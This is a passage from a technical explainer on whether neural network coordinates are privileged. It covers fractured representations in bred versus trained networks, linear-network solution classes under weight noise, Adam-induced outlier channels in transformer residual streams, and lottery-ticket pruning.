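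The main test was a weight sweep, which moves one weight through a range of values, keeps the others fixed and redraws the picture at each value. Sweeps of the bred skull network opened and closed the skull's mouth or made it wink, but the picture was still a skull. One weight in the bred apple network only swung the stem. In the trained networks, sweeps usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. A few changed something recognisable, such as the size of the apple, but they also changed the stem.

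A simple example shows how identical pictures can respond so differently. Let $g$ be a symmetric function that is zero except for a narrow peak around zero. Two ways to draw eyes at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$ are

$$g(|x| - a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x - b) + g(x + c),$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal to 0.5. Raising $a$ moves both eyes outwards, while raising $b$ moves only one of them. Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if it splits one piece of information into separate copies, as the second formula does with the distance of the eyes from the centre. They call it entangled if things that ought to vary separately change together.

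Fracture differs from a lack of axis alignment. In the second formula, one neuron could respond only to the left eye and another only to the right, and both would be monosemantic. A person could label each neuron correctly and still miss that the network has no single setting for how far apart the eyes are.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained skull network might be well organised in some rotated coordinate system. They first redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The patterns became slightly more orderly but were still far less orderly than those in the bred network. They then changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The trained skull still fell apart, so a poor choice of axes probably does not explain the disorder. The bred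 skull still changed in an orderly way, which means that weight sweeps measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights, whichever coordinates one uses, rather than axis alignment.

The bred networks mix sines, Gaussians and other activation functions, which might have made gradient descent difficult. However, networks trained with only ReLUs also developed irregular patterns, which cancelled out before the output.

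### What else differed between breeding and training

The evidence comes from tiny networks and three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues judged the results by eye. They printed a selection of sweeps meant to be representative while showing both kinds of network at their best, and they published the full set. They cite an earlier study that found well-separated controls to be common among Picbreeder networks, so the three examples are probably not flukes.

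The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the two procedures had little in common. The ancestors of the bred skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later versions inherited that structure. Gradient descent started from random weights in a full-sized network and worked directly towards the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the algorithm. In an older experiment they cite, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder had to reproduce given pictures without human guidance, and its networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This is only indirect evidence, since a larger network is not necessarily less organised.

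Breeding also favours networks whose random alterations produce attractive pictures, a property that a loss function does not measure. People chose among altered copies of a network, so networks with this property had more descendants. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which uses the same kind of matched networks, attributes the bred networks' organisation to Picbreeder favouring networks in which small changes produce varied results that people find compelling. If this explanation is right, the weight sweeps tested the bred networks on a property that people had indirectly selected for.

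*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both images and text, choosing the pictures instead of people. One network bred this way drew a skull. Changing its weights altered the image fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. Its neurons were much less fractured than those of the network trained by gradient descent, but none neatly controlled a feature such as the eyes or the mouth.

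Part of the difference also seems to come from the wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the weights that encode a bred network's connections, randomised the others and trained them with Adam. With suitable settings, some hidden neurons developed symmetric patterns, although training never recovered the original solution. In another experiment, they started from an ordinary dense network and repeatedly removed one of any two neurons with very similar patterns, retraining after each round. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining patterns clearer and more symmetric.

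To compare methods, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. A network's score was the share of weights that passed. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero, while their own method scored above zero for every picture. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers. However, a weight that hardly affects the output would also pass this test, so a high score is more direct evidence of robustness than of organisation. The optimiser with the higher scores also reached a lower training loss, so the comparison between optimisers did not hold the loss fixed.

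Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured as well. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gives the right answer for both. Its correct answers could come from a single procedure for addition or from separate procedures that now cover more cases.

### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

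The Picbreeder comparison covers a handful of solutions. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe describe every solution for a network that computes $W_2W_1x$, trained with squared error and with a hidden layer wide enough not to restrict the output. They classify the solutions by what each one minimises besides the training error.

| Class | What it also minimises | Possible hidden representations |
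|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Nearly any |
| Least-squares solutions | The squared entries of the product $W_2W_1$ | Nearly any |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The squared hidden activations and output weights | One, up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | The squared entries of both weight matrices | One, up to rotation and reflection |

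The general solutions include all the others. A least-squares solution gives no output for input directions that never occur in the training data. This restricts only the product of the matrices, so the hidden layer remains almost as free as before. It can stretch and mix the directions that matter for the task and carry information the task does not need, as long as the output weights cancel any interference.

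Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. This solution made the same predictions as solutions whose hidden layers reflected the hierarchy.

Two networks can also share a hidden layer and compute different functions from it. This is a problem for researchers who compare networks, or networks and brains, by using the activations of one to predict those of the other. In simulations, how well this worked depended mainly on which classes the two solutions came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Braun and colleagues also moved a network at random through the set of solutions without changing its output. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working.

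### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

Braun and colleagues then asked what might favour a representation that reflects the task. Accuracy on new data does not favour such a representation, because it depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to input noise depends on the same product, so optimising for it leads to the least-squares solutions but barely constrains the hidden layer.

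Noise in the weights has a different effect. The output weights multiply any error in an input weight, and the hidden activations multiply any error in an output weight. If the noise is independent and suitably scaled in each layer, the expected loss rises in proportion to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Only the minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible. They are the same as the minimum weight-norm solutions if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

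The two-unit linear network from the first section shows what this pressure selects. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. All four encoders in the table let the decoder copy the inputs exactly when there is no noise.

| Hidden units | Axis-aligned? | Sum of squared weights | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
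| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Yes | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ | No | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2$ | No | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| $3x_1$ and $x_2/3$ | Yes | 18.2 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Weight noise penalises unequal stretching, whether or not the units are aligned. The last encoder is perfectly readable but more than four times as sensitive as the rotated one. The best encoders are the rotations and reflections of the first, the same family that remains under weight decay.

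In the hierarchy task, individual hidden units in the two most restricted classes of solutions looked arbitrary, but the training data did determine how similar the activations were for each pair of items. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, these similarities matched the hierarchy. A researcher could therefore recover the task's structure from the whole layer without finding any neuron that represents a category.

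Braun and colleagues tested whether this carries over to ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on images of handwritten digits. They reshaped one network's activations to look like two elephants without changing how it classified any training image. In further tests, they made changes that exactly preserve the output, such as adding neurons with no outgoing weights or rescaling existing ones. Adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy faster in the altered networks than in the originals. Networks with duplicated neurons were less fragile, because the noise partly averages out across the copies. There is no full description of the solutions for these networks, so the experiments cannot establish that weight noise narrows the set of solutions as sharply as in the linear case.

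### Fifty recurrent networks for each condition

The linear theory describes the solutions that exist, regardless of how training reaches them. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the solutions that training produces. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 random starts for each condition. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, which gives it a memory.

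The tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, to compare two pulses separated by a delay, to generate a sine wave of a given frequency, and to track a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed loss for its task, so the networks being compared had similar losses. Most experiments used 128 hidden tanh units.

Huang and colleagues measured differences in three ways:

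- For behaviour, they tested the networks on longer sequences or delays than in training and measured how much the loss varied.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to the way each network's activations change over time, and compared the rules of two networks after the rotation that brought them closest together.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the neurons for the best match.

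They made the tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an additional output.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More hidden units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Low-rank or L1 penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

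In feature learning, a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks caused more feature learning and moved the weights further from their starting values, which Huang and colleagues suggest is one reason the networks' final weights were further apart. To test this, they varied the strength of feature learning on the same task. Stronger feature learning again made the networks' dynamics more similar and their weights less similar. They held feature learning fixed when comparing network sizes, because wider networks otherwise tend to do less of it.

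The choice of measures may explain part of the divergence. If one network's activity is a rotated copy of another's, the two are identical under the measure of dynamics but can be far apart under the measure of weights, which allows only reordering of units. Tanh units generally prevent exact rotations, but they are nearly linear when their inputs are small, so approximate rotations are possible. The weight measurements therefore cannot establish whether the networks found different mechanisms or similar ones in different coordinates.

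The convergence was also limited. Dynamics differed about ten times more, on average, between independently trained networks than between two samples of activity from the same network. When Huang and colleagues compared the activations themselves, ignoring their order in time, the four changes in the table had no consistent effects. They argue that this is unsurprising because recurrent networks compute through changes over time. But for anyone interpreting individual activations, it means that more similar dynamics do not guarantee more similar representations.

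### Fewer solutions are not necessarily readable ones

Ordinary training can miss whole groups of solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains a series of networks and penalises each one if its activity can be predicted linearly from the activity of earlier ones. The usual solutions to the tasks studied store information in stable patterns of activity. The new solutions store it in patterns that change over time, and some performed better under difficult conditions outside the training data. Agreement among ordinary training runs is therefore weak evidence that a task has only one kind of solution.

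Networks can also become more alike for reasons that don't involve the neuron axes. Huang and colleagues made networks more alike with two penalties, an L1 penalty and a low-rank penalty (the nuclear norm of the recurrent weight matrix). Only the L1 penalty depends on the coordinates, so the low-rank penalty can reduce the variety of mechanisms without favouring networks in which each neuron represents one concept.

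A theoretical version of the argument from hard tasks has the same limitation. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), if two networks solve the same hard tasks and neither is larger than necessary, a linear mapping connects their representations. This would explain why researchers can often predict one network's activations from another's. But a linear mapping can combine the activations of different neurons, so it could connect a network with one concept per neuron to one in which every neuron mixes several.

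## Experiments that rotate the coordinates and swap the optimiser

Researchers can test whether training favours a layer's own coordinates by changing those coordinates, or the optimiser, and training the network again. A transformer's residual stream suits this test because rotating it leaves the loss unchanged and plain gradient descent favours no rotation over another. Most transformers, however, are trained with Adam or a close variant.

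### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient for weight $i$ at step $t$, the averages are

$$m_{t,i} = \beta_1 m_{t-1,i} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_{t,i}, \qquad v_{t,i} = \beta_2 v_{t-1,i} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_{t,i}^2,$$

and the weight changes by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}} + \varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average $m$ smooths the gradient, and $v$ tracks how large each weight's gradient tends to be. Because of the division, a weight with consistently small gradients changes by about as much per step as one with consistently large gradients.

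On the first step, Adam's corrected averages are the gradient and its square, so every weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), gradient descent moves them parallel to (3, 4), while Adam moves them parallel to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first coordinate, which is a step parallel to (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The rotation therefore changes the step Adam takes but not the step gradient descent takes, even though the loss and the starting point are the same.

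Rotation affects Adam because Adam squares each entry of the gradient. As Singh points out, squaring the entries of a vector and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove that reordering the weights doesn't change how Adam trains, but rotating them can. They also prove that no rotation changes how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains, where SGD computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The same is true of a version of Adam that divides all the steps by one shared average instead of a separate one for each weight. Xie and colleagues call this version AdaSGD, and Singh uses a nearly identical one called scalar-Adam.

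These proofs do not show how Adam's dependence on the coordinates affects the representations it learns. An optimiser could take different steps in different coordinate systems and still produce representations that look equally mixed in all of them.

### Outliers in the residual stream

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's observation that, in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the coordinates had no special significance, a strong feature would spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a typical coordinate would receive about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of the feature's length.

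They found the same kind of outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted every coordinate that exceeded 6 in size at least once. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them, and the number grew from early to late layers.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used a test based on kurtosis. For a single token, it treats the $d$ coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of the residual stream as samples from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and computes

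$$k = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2}.$$

The final score is the average of $k$ over many tokens. It should be 3 if the coordinates are not special, for the following reasons:

1. Without special coordinates, each feature should point in a random direction.
2. One can draw a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and rescaling the result. The coordinates of each feature therefore look like Gaussian samples.
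3. The activation vector is a sum of features, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian.
4. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its variance.

Even a single outlier has a large effect on the kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates are standard Gaussian samples and one more has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. After a random rotation, the outlier typically adds only about 0.56 to each coordinate, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3.

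In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3, as predicted. They note that a kurtosis above 3 implies that the coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they aren't, because features could line up with the coordinates and still have Gaussian activations.

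### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The model's normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and both operations depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that skips the subtraction and multiplies all coordinates by the same factor. The new model performed just as well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

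Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested rounding as another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in 16-bit arithmetic, adding 0.5 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model, so that the rotations cancelled and only rounding could change the loss. The loss got worse on average, but by a tiny amount compared with its baseline of 3.02 and the variation between random starts.

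Rounding might still matter during training, when the gradients also vary greatly in size. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. The shared-rotation model used the same rotation in every layer, while the independent-rotation model used a separate rotation for every read and every write.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates where the layers compute | Final loss |
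|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same coordinates | Baseline |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model | Same within noise |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers | Same within noise |

With perfect arithmetic, the shared-rotation run would be an ordinary training run described in different coordinates, because neither adding vectors nor this form of RMSNorm depends on the coordinates. In this run, however, the computer stores the activations in different coordinates from the weights. If rounding in the residual stream caused the outliers, they should have appeared in the coordinates used for the activations, but they appeared in those used for the weights, which are also the coordinates in which Adam keeps its averages.

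Independent rotations change the training itself, since the layers no longer share a coordinate system. The outliers almost disappeared, which suggests that they build up when many layers favour the same coordinates. The loss curves differed slightly at first but matched within about a billion tokens. Because a model without aligned outliers reached the same loss, this is good experimental support for the indifference claim in the residual stream. The evidence does not extend to the neurons inside each layer, because none of these rotations were applied to them.

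Elhage and colleagues only provisionally attributed the effect to Adam. It was the strongest remaining candidate after they ruled out other coordinate-dependent operations, but they had not trained a model with a different optimiser, and they said an unidentified mechanism might be involved.

### Replacing Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, replaced the optimiser. They trained 130-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better. All five models in the table have a single normalisation multiplier and a slightly modified attention formula.

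| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by a per-weight gradient scale, as Adam does, but doesn't smooth the gradient. Momentum smooths the gradient without dividing, so its updates don't depend on how the coordinates are rotated. The small excess that remains with momentum must therefore have some other source.

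The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps, which complicates the comparison. Kaul and colleagues designed a variant of Adam, OrthoAdam, that avoids this problem. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It is as adaptive as Adam, but it keeps its averages for the rotated coordinates instead of for individual weights. After the same number of steps as Adam, it reached nearly the same perplexity with no sign of outliers.

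The contrast between Adam and SGD also appears in much smaller models. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam but stays at about 3 with momentum SGD. Both reach the same loss, although SGD takes about 16 times as many steps. These results strengthen the evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis from provisional to strong.

The outliers are also a practical problem, because a few huge values make it hard to store a model's numbers in few bits. Kaul and colleagues used a basic method to convert the weights of GPT-2 models with 1.4 billion parameters to 4 bits. Perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 in the model trained with Adam and the ordinary attention formula, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 in the one trained with OrthoAdam and the modified formula.

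### Attention, normalisation and residual connections

OrthoAdam doesn't always remove the outliers, so Adam can't be their only cause. When Kaul and colleagues gave RMSNorm a separate multiplier for each coordinate, kurtosis returned to 380.9 even with OrthoAdam, and with LayerNorm it was 188.4. Elhage and colleagues had found that outliers can appear without these multipliers when Adam is the optimiser. The two results suggest that a coordinate can become special in more than one way.

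Attention contributes as well. The weights that an attention head places on the available tokens normally add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. It often chooses the first token, the only one that every later token can see. The modified formula lets the total fall below 1:

$$\text{weight on token } i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

With OrthoAdam and the ordinary attention formula, the GPT-2 model had a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and about 20 at later tokens, compared with 142 at later tokens with Adam. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the focus on the first token and the outliers elsewhere are separate phenomena that need separate remedies. Their results for a model of the same size based on Meta's Llama 2 fit this conclusion less well. OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at later tokens almost unchanged, at 169.5 compared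 with 170.0, and changing only the attention formula didn't lower it either. Making both changes lowered it to 6.9.

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, point to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as the reason outliers persist. Without these connections, each output coordinate is a weighted sum of many inputs, which is close to Gaussian if no single input dominates. For independent coordinates and a dense orthogonal weight matrix, Ji and colleagues show that the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian) shrinks at every layer by a factor of about $d$, the number of coordinates. A residual connection passes the original coordinate on unchanged, so an outlier survives from layer to layer.

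Their experiments with 24-layer language models agree with this account. With residual connections and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, excess kurtosis kept growing throughout training. KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole matrices instead of single weights, slowed the growth considerably but did not prevent it. In models without residual connections, excess kurtosis stayed close to zero and was 0.26 in one of the middle layers at the end of training. These models were slightly less accurate, averaging 43.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks compared with 44.9% for the AdamW model.

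However, a residual connection cannot select the coordinates in which outliers appear. Adding two vectors and rotating the sum gives the same result as rotating them first, so the connection preserves outliers equally well in any coordinate system. Something else must cause the outliers to form along the model's own coordinates. Adam or per-coordinate multipliers could do this. That would also explain the result with independent rotations, in which the residual connections were intact but the layers no longer favoured the same coordinates.

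The experiments of Ji and colleagues don't fully separate the two causes. The models without residual connections also started from orthogonal weights and were trained with KL Shampoo, because they became harder to train with AdamW as depth increased. The theory predicts Gaussian activations only when all three conditions hold, so removing the residual connections while keeping an optimiser like Adam should not be enough to produce them.

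### Different solutions from equivalent starts

Adam's coordinates might also affect which function a network learns. Singh studied this in models that multiply two matrices, $UV^{T}$, where rotating the hidden units by $Q$ turns the gradient $G$ of either matrix into $GQ$. An update rule that uses only the current gradient respects this rotation exactly when one can write the update as

$$H(GG^{T})\,G,$$

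where $H$ can be any matrix-valued function. Such a rule clearly works, since $GQ(GQ)^{T} = GG^{T}$, so $H$ stays the same and the update rotates with the gradient. The harder part of the proof shows that no other rule does. In particular, a rule that applies the same nonlinear function to every entry separately always fails, and Adam's first step is of this kind.

Singh then compared nine optimisers on recovering a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements, twice the matrix's degrees of freedom. The matrix has 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and gradient descent's bias towards low rank is an advantage. Gradient descent, scalar-Adam, Muon and Shampoo work the same way however the coordinates are rotated. Muon and Shampoo rescale the gradient as a whole matrix. The other five optimisers (Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor) depend on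 the coordinates.

Error was the distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's size. Across three random starts per optimiser, the highest error for any rotation-respecting optimiser was 0.313 and the lowest for any other was 0.337, so the groups did not overlap. But the gap is narrow, and Singh had given each optimiser the learning rate that recovered the matrix best. At the learning rate that fitted the measurements fastest, Muon, which respects rotation, had an error in the other group's range.

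The pattern also had exceptions in larger problems, up to 256 × 256. Signum, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly when the learning rate fell slowly enough. Shampoo with a fixed stabilising constant did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Respecting rotation guarantees that rotated starts lead to the same product, but does not determine how good that product is.

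Singh also estimated how much of Adam's error comes from the broken symmetry, by modifying Adam to share one gradient scale within each row of $U$ and $V$. Rotating the hidden units then has no effect, but different rows can still take steps of different sizes. The error was 0.461, compared with 0.570 for Adam and 0.201 for scalar-Adam. By this estimate, the broken symmetry accounts for about 30% of the difference between Adam and scalar-Adam. The rest comes from the unequal step sizes, which help weak directions grow early and so weaken the low-rank bias.

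Attention heads have the same symmetry and allow a cleaner test. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two networks in a pair started out computing exactly the same function and received the same data in the same order, but one had its queries and keys rotated relative to the other's. Control pairs had no rotation but differed by random changes of about one part in ten million.

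With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs drifted apart no more than the controls. With Adam, they were about 10,000 times as far apart as the controls after the first step. By the end of training, the products $W_Q^{T}W_K$ of the paired networks differed by 56% of their size. Rotating the coordinates cannot change this product, so the networks had learned different attention patterns.

Adam and gradient descent still reach different solutions when the steps are small. Singh used factored models to fill in missing values in four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. Even at tiny step sizes, the distance between the matrices found by Adam and by gradient descent was at least 500 times larger than the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. These measurements establish that the choice of coordinates affects the outcome under Adam,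 but they don't show whether the hidden units became easier to read, because a network can reach a different solution without becoming more aligned.

### When rotating the weights slows Adam down

Elhage and colleagues found that rotating the residual stream had no lasting effect on the loss. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. They rotated the gradients, computed Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotated the step back, much as OrthoAdam does. With a rotation that mixed all the weights in the network, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16% more slowly and a vision transformer 96% more slowly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network for images, was barely affected. SGD, which such a rotation should not affect, performed identically with and without it.

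The results are compatible because the experiments mixed different sets of weights.

| Experiment | Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, independent rotations | Weights along the residual-stream side of each matrix | None beyond noise |
| Maes and colleagues, by output neuron | Incoming weights of one neuron | No significant slowdown |
| Maes and colleagues, by input neuron | Outgoing weights of one neuron | Some slowdown |
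| Maes and colleagues, by layer | All the weights in one layer | More slowdown |
| Maes and colleagues, global | All the weights in the network | 16% slower for GPT-2, 96% for the vision transformer |

A matrix that reads from the residual stream has one row of incoming weights for each neuron it feeds. Rotating the stream mixes weights only within these rows, and Maes and colleagues found this kind of rotation harmless. In a matrix that writes to the stream, the same rotation mixes each neuron's outgoing weights, and this slowed training somewhat. However, when they rotated one type of layer at a time, even mixing all of a layer's weights did little damage in most cases.

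The most sensitive layer was the embedding, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Mixing the weights of different tokens slowed training more than rotating any other type of layer. Mixing only the weights within each token's vector had no noticeable effect, and that is all a rotation of the residual stream does to the embedding. Maes and colleagues suspect that token frequency explains this. A rare token has a gradient on few training steps and a common one on nearly all of them, so it helps to have a separate step size for each. A global rotation mixes the gradients of rare and common tokens, which makes Adam's step sizes more alike across the whole network.

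The matrices that compute attention values don't fit this pattern. They also read from the residual stream, yet rotating them by output neuron hurt about as much as mixing all their weights. When Maes and colleagues rotated every layer by output neuron, GPT-2 trained slightly better than usual, so this effect was apparently too small to show.

So Adam benefits from the standard coordinates, but mostly from those that have a meaning before training starts, such as which token a weight belongs to. The network has no symmetry that lets one mix the weights of two tokens and undo the mixing later. The coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning before training, and rotating them reduces Adam's benefit only slightly.

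Xie and colleagues measure how well a coordinate system suits Adam by summing the absolute values of all the second derivatives of the loss. For a loss of $w_1^2/2$, the sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same loss has four second derivatives of size 1/2, so the sum is 2. In their experiments, random rotations raised this sum and slowed Adam. On GPT-2, rotated Adam was slower even than AdaSGD, so separate step sizes in arbitrary coordinates were worse than one shared step size. The sum does not fully account for Adam's performance, though. Maes and colleagues found that rotating by output neuron also raised it, without making Adam perform worse.

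The standard coordinates are not the best ones for Adam either. Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 faster by running Adam in coordinates derived from each layer's gradients and updated every few hundred steps. DePavia and colleagues had found that slightly rotating the data in a two-dimensional task straightened Adam's decision boundary. When they ran Adam in coordinates based on the main directions of the gradients, it learned a curved boundary again, whichever way they rotated the data. Adam favours whatever coordinates it runs in, and those are the neuron basis only because programmers usually store the weights that way.

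### Outlier channels and concepts

The alignment that Adam produces in the residual stream consists of a few coordinates with extreme values, rather than one concept on each coordinate. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, these outliers made up at most 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer. The other coordinates could mix concepts as thoroughly as they would after a random rotation.

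The outlier coordinates may not represent concepts either. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, and hypothesise that these are by-products of the optimiser and do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. A coordinate that is large for every sentence does little to distinguish one sentence from another, though its exact value could still carry information. Their evidence consists of activation plots for different inputs rather than a systematic search for concepts.

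The kurtosis test cannot show whether individual coordinates represent single concepts. Suppose that each coordinate represents one concept, and that a tenth of the concepts are present for any given token, with Gaussian strengths. The kurtosis is then 30. Now suppose that 1,279 coordinates each mix many concepts and look Gaussian, while the last one always has a value of about 15. The kurtosis is again about 30. A researcher has to look at what the individual coordinates respond to in order to tell these two networks apart.

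## What lottery tickets show about sparsity and coordinates

Engineers can often delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy. This is called *pruning*, and the usual method is to set the smallest weights to zero. Each remaining weight connects one particular neuron to another, so a heavily pruned network can look as if training had built a simple structure along the network's own coordinates and then hidden it among unnecessary weights. If so, ordinary training would already produce nearly readable weights, and researchers would only have to remove the unnecessary ones.

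### Pruning, resetting and retraining

For years, engineers could prune a network after training but struggled to train an equally sparse one from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that this works if the sparse network starts from the right values. Their procedure, *iterative magnitude pruning*, has five steps:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
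2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, smallest first.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Train again with the deleted weights held at zero, and repeat from step 3.

The *mask* records which weights survive. If the surviving weights, trained alone from their saved values, match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps, they form a *winning ticket*. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, every ordinary network contains one at the start, because some of its many subnetworks have lucky starting weights. In many later studies, researchers reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. This is called *rewinding*, and it often helps.

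Frankle and Carbin's smallest network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. They deleted about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. With 21% of the weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. It still matched the full network with 3.6% left, or about 9,600 weights. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of the weights remained.

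These results depend on the starting weights as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new starting weights, the digit network fell below its original accuracy with 21.1% of its weights left, while the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%. The starting weights seem to matter less when pruning is moderate. VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, could lose up to 80% of them and still train well from a new random start.

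Larger networks also needed more careful training. At its usual learning rate, VGG-19 produced winning tickets only if the rate rose gradually from zero at the start of training. ResNet-18, another image network, produced them only at lower learning rates, even with this gradual increase.

### Why a ticket looks like aligned structure

A network's weights form a point in a space with one coordinate per weight. A lottery ticket that keeps 3.6% of the weights is a point with more than 96% of its coordinates at zero. A random rotation of the space would make nearly all the point's coordinates non-zero, which seems to imply that the original coordinates are special.

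This reasoning is appealing for the two-unit linear network, where only an aligned encoder has two zeros among its four weights. So if pruning can remove half the weights of a trained encoder without hurting performance, the encoder must have been aligned.

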